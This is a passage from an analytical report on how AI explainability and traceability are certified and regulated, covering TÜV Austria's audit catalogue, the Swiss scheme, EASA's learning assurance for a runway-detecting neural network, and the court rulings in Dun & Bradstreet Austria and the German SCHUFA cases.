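The testing company TÜV Austria developed its scheme with the Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit catalogue of about 200 requirements covering secure software development, the model and its data, and ethics and data protection. The developers first check their own system against the requirements. Auditors then review the documentation, interview the people responsible and carry out a technical inspection. The certificate is valid for three years, with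 a monitoring audit every year and after major changes.

The certificate covers one trained model, which the provider must not alter afterwards. Even a small update requires a follow-up audit, though usually a shorter one. This is stricter than the AI Act, under which a provider can plan its retraining in advance and keep its original declaration.

The scheme rests on Winter and colleagues' unusual view that learned models are white boxes, because a developer can trace and repeat every calculation in them. They accept that no human can understand the whole process, but they do not think explanations solve this. They argue that people's reasons for their own complex decisions are mostly justifications after the fact, and that convincing arguments are often untrue. They therefore consider it a mistake to require justifications for a model's decisions until some method ensures that an explanation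 correctly represents the causes.

The auditors examine the data and the training method rather than trying to interpret the finished model. They check, for example, that the developers kept test data separate from training data and that the performance target makes sense. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, accuracy is a poor target, because a model that declares everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every patient with the disease. The model also has to reach a minimum performance on the test data, and more critical applications need a field test with entirely new data.

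Much of this evidence comes from the provider. During the technical inspection, auditors check records such as test reports and measurement results, and an independent party has to supervise the field test only at the higher levels of criticality. The four levels are based on the harm a failure could cause. At level 2 people could suffer limited, temporary harm, and at level 3 someone could die. Explainability is required at levels 3 and 4, but in 2021 the catalogue covered only levels 1 and 2, so no system that TÜV Austria could certify under it had to explain its results. The provider did have to supply a user manual and full technical documentation. The skin-lesion software would probably belong at level 3, because a missed melanoma can kill, so it could not have been certified.

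TÜV Austria, the university and a software research centre in Hagenberg now run a joint venture for this work, TRUSTIFAI. Its press release of September 2026, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), describes services for companies ranging from a first gap analysis to certification by TÜV Austria. The release lists technical performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use as assessment areas, but not explainability. It also does not give the levels of criticality the scheme now covers. TRUSTIFAI says it has applied the method in numerous projects but names no certified system, so a buyer cannot learn from the release what a certificate shows about transparency.

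### Switzerland: 95 methods and a worked example

Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed the Swiss scheme with CertX, a certification company. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes how they analysed 38 documents, including EU law, technical standards and the Fraunhofer catalogue, and turned them into objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method to apply to the model. The scheme has 29 objectives and 53 means of compliance for transparency.

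The researchers' main complaint is that laws and standards do not specify which methods an assessor should use, so they evaluated 95 technical methods and linked selected ones to the objectives. Their count is a little unclear, because they describe the 95 methods in one place as covering transparency, reliability, safety and security, and in another as all belonging to reliability, with 50 selected for trials. They also built software that stores every version of the code, data and model, and repeats the tests whenever the code or data change. A provider can use it during development, or a certifier to test a client's model.

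The Swiss software has an advantage for traceability because it creates an archive as the developers work, whereas under the Fraunhofer catalogue the provider describes its own archive. The advantage is less clear for explanations. The software uses open-source toolboxes to generate them, and Forster and colleagues concede that it is uncertain whether these toolboxes are suitable for assessing compliance, because their makers developed them largely without certification in mind. They also mention Quantus, which measures the quality of explanations, but do not include it among the toolboxes they mainly relied on.

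Forster and colleagues piloted the scheme on two real applications, a skin-lesion classifier and a system that detects vehicles on construction sites. They regard the pilots as evidence that the scheme is effective, but give no figures for either pilot and do not state whether either system met the requirements.

*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, gives figures for a separate demonstration. The team applied a small part of the scheme to its own skin-lesion network, using a public collection of 25,331 images. They chose an example unrelated to their industrial partners' systems to keep the partners anonymous.

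To test reliability, Denzel and colleagues added camera noise and brightness changes to the test images, running 1,000 simulations per image at each level. Mean accuracy was 72.6 per cent with slight brightness changes and 67.5 per cent with strong noise and brightness changes together. The average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 9 to 21 percentage points. The uncertainty was large, with a worst-case interval of 35 points either side of the mean accuracy, which puts its upper end above 100 per cent. They set no accuracy target, so the results do not show whether the network would pass.

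Their evidence on transparency is much weaker. They decided that physicians and developers needed explanations, and left out patients. They then applied SHAP to an image of a melanoma and compared the result with the signs doctors look for, such as an asymmetric shape and an irregular colour. They write that the SHAP values "seem to support these heuristics overall". This test again compares the explanation with human judgement, but it uses only one image, and a network that relied on rulers might have passed it.

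They also used a technique that shows which patterns a network responds to most strongly, and found visibly different patterns in a well-trained and a badly configured version of the network. This comparison comes closer to the Fraunhofer sanity check because it shows that the technique reacts to changes in the model. But they did not report the same comparison for SHAP, which produces the explanations that physicians would see. They acknowledge that research on metrics for explanations is lacking.

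| Scheme | Tests on the model | Evidence from the provider's documents | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Tests of the explanations, by the provider or the assessor | Risk analysis, criteria, choice of model, archives and logs | Covered unless transparency has a low rating |
| TÜV Austria, 2021 | Performance on test data; a field test from level 2 | Origin of the data, training method, test reports | Required only at levels the catalogue did not yet cover |
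| Swiss scheme | Automated tests of accuracy, robustness and confidence; explanation tools | Choice of audience, criteria and methods | Judged by eye in the published example |

### Certificates that leave the model alone

Other certificates concern the organisation or its design decisions. The IEEE Standards Association, part of the engineers' association IEEE, runs *IEEE CertifAIEd*, which has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It describes transparency as "Clear, explainable design and operational choices." The maker of the skin-lesion software could explain clearly why it chose a neural network and which clinics may use it, yet be unable to explain a single diagnosis. Denzel and colleagues describe the programme as an assessment of processes, and find it and similar initiatives, including Fraunhofer's, vague about technical methods. They were promoting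 a rival scheme, and their criticism seems harsh on Fraunhofer's catalogue, which describes how to retrain a network on shuffled labels.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is even less direct evidence about the product, because it covers only the company's management system. It has some value for traceability, since good records depend on someone being responsible for them, but it gives a hospital no evidence about the heat maps.

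### What experts in certification think of explanations

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI (XAI) and certification about whether explanations belong in certification at all. The interviews took place between January and March 2024, and all the experts came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, so the group may share some of the researchers' views.

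The interviewees broadly fell into two camps. One expected explanations to play only a minor part in certification. Some thought that other requirements, such as minimum performance, would be enough. Others believed that explanations of complex models are not robust or understandable enough, and cannot become so. The other camp wanted certification to include explanations, and many of its members had used them to find problems early in development. Even they often described explanations as a small piece of evidence, to be combined with testing, formal proofs of particular properties and human inspection.

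Almost all interviewees agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, now or in the future, or that measuring it will at least require user studies. This makes it difficult for the schemes to assess. The Fraunhofer catalogue provides for user studies, but these cannot show whether a heat map is accurate.

Two interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard, but assume that the evidence is correct and have no process for checking this. For ordinary products, correctness is mostly a question of the manufacturer's honesty. With AI systems, however, even an honest manufacturer can submit a false explanation, because explanation methods can be wrong without anyone noticing. A dishonest manufacturer can also produce almost any explanation it likes. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for the correctness of explanations. Manufacturers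 can hardly guarantee it, and certifiers would need deep knowledge of the methods to check how an explanation was produced.

Winter and colleagues confirm part of this from the certifier's side. They write that in an audit, checking that a process exists is often more constructive than verifying that it is correct. The Fraunhofer sanity check is an exception in principle, because it could reveal that an explanation method ignores the model. But the check is optional and tests the method as a whole, so the interviewees' point still holds for any single explanation.

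Supporters of explanations can reasonably reply that certification exists mainly to prevent harmful defects, so anything that finds defects is useful, with or without a metric. Suppose a heat map highlights the ruler in a photograph. A developer can cover the ruler, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the developer has found a real flaw, whether or not the heat map was faithful. Winter and colleagues have doubts about explanations but accept this use. They cite a competition to recognise whale calls in which one team reached almost 100 per cent accuracy using only the lengths, times and order of the audio files, and suggest that interpretability methods may reveal such obvious shortcuts.

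However, the argument holds only when an explanation reveals something. A hundred heat maps that all highlight the lesion are weak evidence that the network has no flaws, because an unfaithful method could produce the same maps. An assessor should therefore give more weight to a record of the errors that developers found, confirmed and fixed than to a folder of convincing explanations.

Many of the people Fresz and colleagues interviewed also called for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, so that companies would know what to do. That is hard to reconcile with their doubts about measuring explainability. Two argued that standards bodies are poorly equipped to settle this, because explainability is more a social question than a technical one. For example, the Swiss researchers had to decide whether a patient should get an explanation, or only her dermatologist, before they could choose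 a method.

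## Aviation: tracing a neural network from requirement to flight

Aircraft certifiers expect much stricter traceability than any of these schemes require. For ordinary software, they want a written trail linking every requirement, in both directions, to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. A neural network breaks that trail, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years working out what evidence could replace it. EASA has also set out which explanations engineers, accident investigators and pilots need.

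### From requirement to code and back

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) names the main standards: ARP4754A for developing a system, DO-178 for its software and DO-254 for its hardware. Engineers follow them in a V-shaped process. They first break the requirements for the aircraft into increasingly detailed ones, until a programmer can write code from them, and then work back up the V, testing each level against its requirements.

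Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The engineers turn this into a software requirement with exact conditions and a time limit. A programmer writes a few lines of code for it, and a tester tries 499, 500 and 501 feet with the gear up and down. Every item carries a reference to the one it came from, so an assessor can start from the requirement and find the code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement is suspect, because it might do something nobody asked for. Testers also measure which parts of the code their tests ran, and must account for any part that never ran.

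The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do, from level A, where it could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety.

### Where a neural network breaks the trail

In a project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, studied a system that uses a camera and a neural network to guide landings. This section uses a simplified version of that system with invented figures. The network marks the four corners of the runway in each image from a forward-facing camera, and a display shows the pilot the outline.

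The programmers write code that multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the results. They can trace this code to a requirement in the usual way. But the network's ability to find a runway comes from several million weights set during training, and no requirement states that a particular weight should be 0.173. Measuring which code the tests ran no longer helps, because processing a single image runs almost every line whether or not the network finds the runway. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that breaking down requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

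EASA keeps the traditional method for the system as a whole and adds "learning assurance" for the learned part. The provider has to show, with adequate confidence, that it found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as required on new data and withstands disturbances. EASA (2024) set out the details in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI, which is guidance and not yet law.

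### The runway detector in the W-shaped process

The first Daedalean project also produced the sequence of steps for learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report on a second joint project, describes this sequence as a W. The W has a second dip because engineers verify the network twice, once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's computer.

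The provider starts by listing the operating conditions for the whole system, which might be daylight approaches from 3,000 feet down to 200 feet in visibility of at least five kilometres. The network needs a more detailed list, called its operational design domain, which also covers conditions a pilot would never specify, such as image brightness and blur from a vibrating camera. Each condition has a range, and one range can depend on another. Experts review the list, and the provider then uses it to decide which images to collect.

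The data requirements cover the accuracy and resolution of the images, the quality of the labels (the runway corners that people marked by hand), protection against corruption, and the origin of every item. The provider must be able to trace its finished data sets back to the source images through every intermediate version, and to show that it can repeat each operation. For example, an assessor should be able to see that someone cropped an image, brightened it and corrected a label. When data come from outside, however, EASA lets the provider choose a stage after image capture as the "origin", provided it explains how the source was managed up to that point.

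The images also have to cover the operational design domain. As one check, EASA suggests dividing each condition into bands and counting the images in every combination. Six conditions with ten bands each give a million combinations, so a collection of 200,000 images leaves at least 800,000 empty. A later check on the trained network is easier to meet because it requires coverage only of every pair of conditions. Six conditions form 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,500 in total. But this check could miss a fault that appears only when low sun, rain and a blurred image coincide.

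The provider divides the images into one set for training the network, one for choosing between versions of it, and one for the final test. For safety-related systems, the test set must not share any image with the other two. This rule is weak on its own for video, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are different images but nearly identical. Keeping all images of some airports out of training would make the test better.

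During training, the provider records the network's design, the settings, the error curves and the results on the second set, and shows that it can reproduce the training. The network must then stop learning, because EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in operation.

The first verification measures the trained network on the test images. Engineers add sensor noise, try fog and snow, feed in images from outside the operational design domain and search for small changes that fool the network. EASA also wants a "generalisation bound", a guaranteed limit on how much worse the network will do in flight than in development. One classic bound on this gap $G$ is

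$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and $d$ measures how many different patterns this type of network could fit. For a network with $d$ of one million, ten million images and a risk of 1 per cent, the bound is about 0.55. The error rate in flight could then be 55 percentage points higher than in training, which is no guarantee worth having. Bringing the figure down to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the provider has an unreasonable amount of data.

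A large test set can avoid this problem. A standard statistical formula shows that about 23,000 independent test images are enough to establish, with 99 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one, however complex the network is. This holds only if the images in flight resemble those in the test, which is why the operational design domain is so important. One percentage point is also a wide margin in aviation, so other parts of the system have to catch some of the errors.

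The second verification checks the installed network. To fit the network onto an aircraft's computer, engineers may round its weights to fewer digits or remove connections that seem to matter little. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that the performance guarantees still hold afterwards. The provider therefore runs the same test images through the installed version, explains any differences in the results, and tests that version with the real camera and computer. EASA notes that its existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, which often run neural networks.

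A final round examines whether the earlier checks were adequate, for example whether the test images covered the operational design domain. By then an assessor can trace a corner that the network misplaced back to the installed version, the training run, the data sets and the source images. The records can't show which of those images led the network to put the corner there, or what in the new image the network responded to.

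### Explanations for engineers, investigators and pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are for engineers, certifiers and safety investigators, while EXP-10 to EXP-19 are for "end users", such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

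| | Engineers, certifiers, investigators | Pilots and other end users |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Link inputs to outputs, find remaining bias, rule out unintended behaviour | Judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| Form | Methods that the provider chooses and documents, such as saliency maps | Clear and unambiguous, with detail that suits the task and the person's experience |
| Timing | During development or after an event | Before, during or after an action, and on request |
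| Monitoring | A confidence value for outputs; checks that inputs and outputs stay within limits | Procedures for low confidence; warnings in time to act |
| Correctness | No separate objective | The provider must "ensure the validity" of each explanation |

The timing of an explanation matters far more in a cockpit than in a bank. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, however, a pilot may have no use for an explanation until afterwards. EASA also counts training as a form of advance explanation, since a pilot who knows how a system usually works can often interpret its behaviour without further explanation.

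Some systems need no new explanations. EASA sorts AI applications into levels by how much authority the system has. At the lowest level, 1A, the system only improves the information people already get. A runway outline on a display would probably belong there, and the existing rules for cockpit displays would be enough. If the system also advised the pilot to abandon the landing, it would be assisting with a decision, and the objectives for pilots would apply.

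Objective EXP-17, on validity, is stricter than anything in the AI Act about explanations of single outputs. Suppose the system advises against landing and gives "runway obstructed" as the reason. On a natural reading of EXP-17, the provider would have to show that an obstruction, rather than a patch of glare, led to the advice. EASA describes how a provider might comply with most of the neighbouring objectives, but it gives no method for EXP-17.

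The methods EASA lists for engineers, which include saliency maps and local approximations, don't fill the gap. EASA calls them illustrative for now, because they apply mainly to networks that process images, and expects them to change as research and standards progress. The confidence value is useful but doesn't fill the gap either, because a network can be 98 per cent confident about the wrong strip of tarmac.

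### What the recorder has to keep

EXP-09 requires the provider to make it possible to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved. EASA distinguishes three uses of this data. The airline monitors whether its crews use the system safely, the provider looks for drift from the conditions it designed for, and official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents.

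For the first two, the records must be good enough to detect a deviation from expected behaviour, date it, measure its size and reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it. Investigators need more:

- the exact sequence of inputs to the system and outputs from it;
- signs that communication or cooperation between the system and the crew had broken down, which may require voice recordings or images of the crew's actions;
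- any unexpected behaviour that could help explain the event.

On an aircraft, these data must be in crashworthy memory that keeps them for long periods without power. Investigators also need a way to find the memory, tools to read it if it is damaged, and documents that explain how to convert its contents into a form people can analyse. Article 12 of the AI Act, by comparison, leaves most providers to decide what to log.

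The runway detector's inputs are camera images. If an aircraft touches down beside the runway, investigators who have those images and the installed version of the network can replay the approach. They can also paint out a shadow in one image to see whether the predicted runway corners move, which would directly test a suspected cause. Good records can therefore partly make up for a missing explanation. But this works only if someone has kept the images themselves, and it is unclear from EASA's phrase "sequence of inputs" whether a compressed or thinned-out recording would be enough.

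### The three criteria in EASA's ethics assessment

EASA also asks every provider for an ethics-based assessment and suggests using the expert group's ALTAI list. The transparency part adds almost no work, because EASA treats all of ALTAI's transparency questions as answered once the provider meets the technical objectives. An annex matches each question to the corresponding objectives.

The traceability questions lead to version control, data recording and monitoring in service. This is the strongest match, although some entries cite outdated numbers. The annex refers to EXP-04 for data recording, for example, when EXP-04 in the same document concerns the confidence value. (It is an odd slip in a guide to traceability.)

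ALTAI has two questions on explainability. The first is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, for which EASA refers to EXP-10 to EXP-16. That range excludes EXP-17, so a provider could answer the ethics question without addressing validity. The second is whether the organisation continuously surveys users on their understanding. EASA changed "survey" to "assess" and assigned this question to its safety monitoring.

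Under the communication objectives, end users must be told, in a manual or by the system itself, that they are dealing with an AI system, and training covers its limits. EASA dropped the question about communicating benefits because it has nothing to do with safety risk. The objectives do not require informing passengers. EASA equates ALTAI's "subjects" with the general public and regards safety rules as their protection. This approach is defensible for a runway detector, since passengers have no decision to contest, but it would be a poor model for credit scoring.

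### The rules in late 2026

The AI Act reaches aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal sets up a general framework covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this framework in the rules for individual areas of aviation.

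Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses by 10 September and that the second proposal was still to come. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 3 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds systems that learn by trial and error, systems built on explicit rules and logic, and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. When no pilot is present, nobody receives the explanations that the objectives require for pilots, so explaining the system's behaviour depends more on engineers and recordings.

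The provider of a runway detector has detailed guidance but no finished rules. EASA can already apply the guidance in individual certification projects. Werner and colleagues expected ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for certifying AI in aviation, to appear in 2026.

Ryan describes a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options. The company already promises that crews will be able to trace the assistant's reasoning. If EXP-17 becomes a rule in its present form, Kairós will have to show that the reasoning on the screen is valid.

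### Whether process evidence can replace understanding

Supporters of learning assurance argue that a pilot needs the outline to be in the right place, and that engineers can measure this without knowing how the network finds it. Cima and colleagues combine performance guarantees from testing, monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and conventional filtering and tracking. A filter could, for instance, reject a runway that appears to jump 200 metres between two images. EASA goes further and calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. Putting learning assurance first makes sense, because an explanation of an unreliable network would be of little use to a pilot. TÜV Austria similarly decided to examine data and training instead of interpreting the finished model.

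Cima and colleagues report that others have successfully tried the W-shaped process in further aviation applications. Together, the two Daedalean projects investigated every step of the process, the first using the landing system and the second using a system that detects other aircraft. However, a successful trial does not certify a system, and several of Cima's co-authors worked for Daedalean, which wants to sell such systems.

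Werner and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center accept learning assurance but find EASA's guidance incomplete, because it sets objectives without specifying the tools and methods for meeting them. They also find that it gives little help in defining an operational design domain that can be traced back to the system's operating conditions. They developed a tabular notation for this and tried it on a collision-avoidance system, where it produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts. They say their method meets only some of EASA's objectives and can't support a complete safety argument.

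A deeper objection, which EASA partly concedes, is that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network transparent enough. Suppose nearly every runway in the training images has bright approach lights, and the network has learned to place the runway's corners relative to them. The network passes if the test airports have the same lights, but at a small airfield without them it draws the outline in a field. The process would catch this if "approach lights" were on the list of operating conditions, because someone would notice that runways without them were missing. If nobody thought of the lights, the fault would remain even if every record were in order. EASA admits that nobody can list all the backgrounds an image might have.

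Even an unreliable explanation can help here, as with the ruler in the skin-lesion photographs. If a saliency map highlighted the lights, an engineer could test their effect and add them to the list of operating conditions.

How much understanding an assessor needs also depends on the task. The collision-avoidance system that Werner and colleagues used contains networks that compress a large table of precalculated advice. Engineers can compare the networks with the original table, and Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design that guarantees the result is correct, so nobody has to understand the networks. No such table exists for the images a camera might take on approach, so process evidence for the runway detector supports a claim about its performance in the conditions that someone thought to test.

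EASA's approval limits reflect this. At first it will approve networks trained on labelled examples, such as the runway detector, only below the two highest levels of criticality, partly because it does not yet have ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. The detector might qualify if it outlined the runway for a pilot who can also see it, but not if it guided a landing in thick fog, where an error could destroy the aircraft.

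## A refused phone contract in Austria: what a court requires of an explanation

Unlike an airline passenger, someone who is refused a contract has a decision to contest, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to information about it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on what that information must contain. The case concerned a €10-a-month phone contract.

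Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company may make them if, for example, a contract requires it or the person consents, but the person can then give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, which is not binding. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still maintained that there was no general right to an explanation.

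### What the scoring company told the customer

A mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

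In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". The court found that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final. D&B sent nothing further, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had done enough.

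CK then turned to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points.

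The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check the information.

The information D&B gave CK showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that if nobody could verify such information, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. It therefore asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can find out whether the decision was actually based on it, that is, whether the explanation is faithful.

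### What the Court held

The CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of the result in the person's own case. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data were used in the decision. The Court derived this right from the right to contest an automated decision, because a person cannot effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

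A company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court is stricter here than the expert group of 2019, which accepted substitutes where no explanation is possible.

For a certifier, the important words are "actually applied". If D&B told CK that it had weighted her data equally but produced the operator's score in some other way, its information was inadequate, however clearly written. The Court held that CK could obtain the credit profile the operator had relied on. If the Vienna court found that the mismatch was real, D&B also had to explain the difference between the two results.

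The Court was less direct about verification. It combined the Vienna court's question with two others and answered all three by stating what a company must explain. It discussed checking only for CK's personal data, which she has a separate right to see and correct. It did not require the explanation to contain enough information for her to test it. CK is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but it is unclear whether she is entitled to the information she would need to show that an explanation is false.

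### Three true answers to one refusal

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation of a credit profile transparent and intelligible enough if it showed CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It is short and easy to understand, but it gives the company a lot of choice.

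Suppose a lender uses this formula, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

$$\text{Score} = 2 \times \text{monthly income} - 3 \times \text{debt} + 4 \times \text{years at address}$$

The pass mark is 10. An applicant with a monthly income of €2,000, a debt of €1,000 and two years at her address scores 4 − 3 + 8 = 9, so the lender refuses her. Any of these changes would have got her the loan:

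| Change | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| €500 more monthly income | 2 × 2.5 − 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 | 10 |
| About €333 less debt | 2 × 2 − 3 × 2/3 + 4 × 2 | 10 |
| Three more months at the address | 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 4 × 2.25 | 10 |

Combinations work too, such as €200 more income and €200 less debt. All these answers are true, and the lender chooses which to give. She might pay off some debt and apply again next month if the lender names debt, but she may give up if it names income. Rewarding long residence counts against recent immigrants and young people who have just left home. A lender that would rather not reveal how heavily it does this can truthfully name income in every letter.

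Requiring the lender to report the smallest change would not determine which change to report, because there is no obvious way to compare €333 with three months.

An applicant also learns little about the model from a counterfactual. Suppose another lender ignores debt and address and uses the formula 2 × income + 5. The same applicant again scores 9, and €500 more income would again get her the loan. Both lenders could send her the same letter, so she could not learn from it which of her data the lender used. The Court requires that she be able to understand this. So on the most natural reading, a single counterfactual is not enough by itself, although the Court's suggestion could be taken to mean that it is.

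Telling her all three changes would be much better. She is one point short, so €500 of income, €333 of debt and three months at the address are each worth one point. From this she could work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, which is most of the formula, and the lender might regard that as a trade secret. With a neural network, the three figures would describe the model's behaviour only for applicants similar to her.

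An assessor with access to the model can check any of these statements by changing the input and running the case again. To catch a lender that selects which statements to give, the assessor could also require the lender to report every realistic change to a single input, or to fix its method of choosing in advance. The assessor could then re-run past refusals on the original version of the model to see whether the lender followed the rule.

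### Trade secrets, and who can check the explanation

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

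| Who checks | Access | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | Her own data, her score and the explanation | Errors in her data; contradictions like the one CK met |
| The data protection authority | All personal data and information it needs for its tasks, under a duty of secrecy | Whether the explanation matches the model, if it re-runs the case |
| A court | What it orders the parties to disclose, with an expert to examine it | The same, for the case before it |

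Access to the expert's list of other scores matters because many formulas could produce CK's score, so one that does is not necessarily the one D&B used. For the invented lender above, the data and scores of three sufficiently different applicants would determine the three weights, and a fourth applicant would start to test them. With a hundred applicants, the lender could hardly present a false formula as the real one. But the list contains other people's data, so the authority or court would normally have to examine it first, and CK might never see it.

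The Vienna court had suggested that these bodies could also check independently whether the company's information was true. In its answer, the CJEU mentioned only the weighing of interests. An authority can use its investigative powers to go further, but the CJEU did not require it to recalculate anyone's score.

Within two weeks, the Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that it would apply a high standard. A general description of the scoring procedure would probably not be enough, and the information had to concern the individual case. The authority warned that companies could be fined for failing to inform people or to cooperate with it. It repeated the Court's suggestion about counterfactuals but did not say how to choose them.

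### When a score counts as a decision

On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. That ruling addressed an objection D&B could have raised, that it decided nothing because the phone operator refused the contract. Without this rule, the applicant could easily have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the operator does not know how the score was produced and the bureau could say that it did not refuse her.

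Two newer laws add rights to an explanation. One is the AI Act, whose Article 86 applies to decisions that are based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III and that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, such as when a loan officer consults a score and then decides for herself.

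The date on which Article 86 starts to apply is open to dispute. The article is separate from the technical requirements for high-risk systems, so the right it grants appears to have existed since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But the high-risk rules for Annex III systems have been postponed to December 2027, and a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then.

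Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because the new Consumer Credit Directive already covers explanations of credit decisions. Under that directive, lenders must clearly explain a creditworthiness assessment whenever any automated processing was involved, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026.

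### The German courts

SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). German courts were slow to take up the CJEU's rulings. In September 2026 the law professor Janal complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that the civil courts had mostly carried on as before and were finding new arguments for their old positions.

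Three weeks later, on 21 October, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's top civil court, decided four SCHUFA cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the lead case. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed to businesses in the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the most influential criteria and to explain how informative his score was.

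SCHUFA's appeal formally succeeded. The BGH found parts of the order too vague and sent the case back because the Dresden court had not examined whether any score had affected the claimant. A score counts as affecting him only if a business relied on it heavily when deciding about a contract. The right to an explanation may therefore not cover SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform the person concerned.

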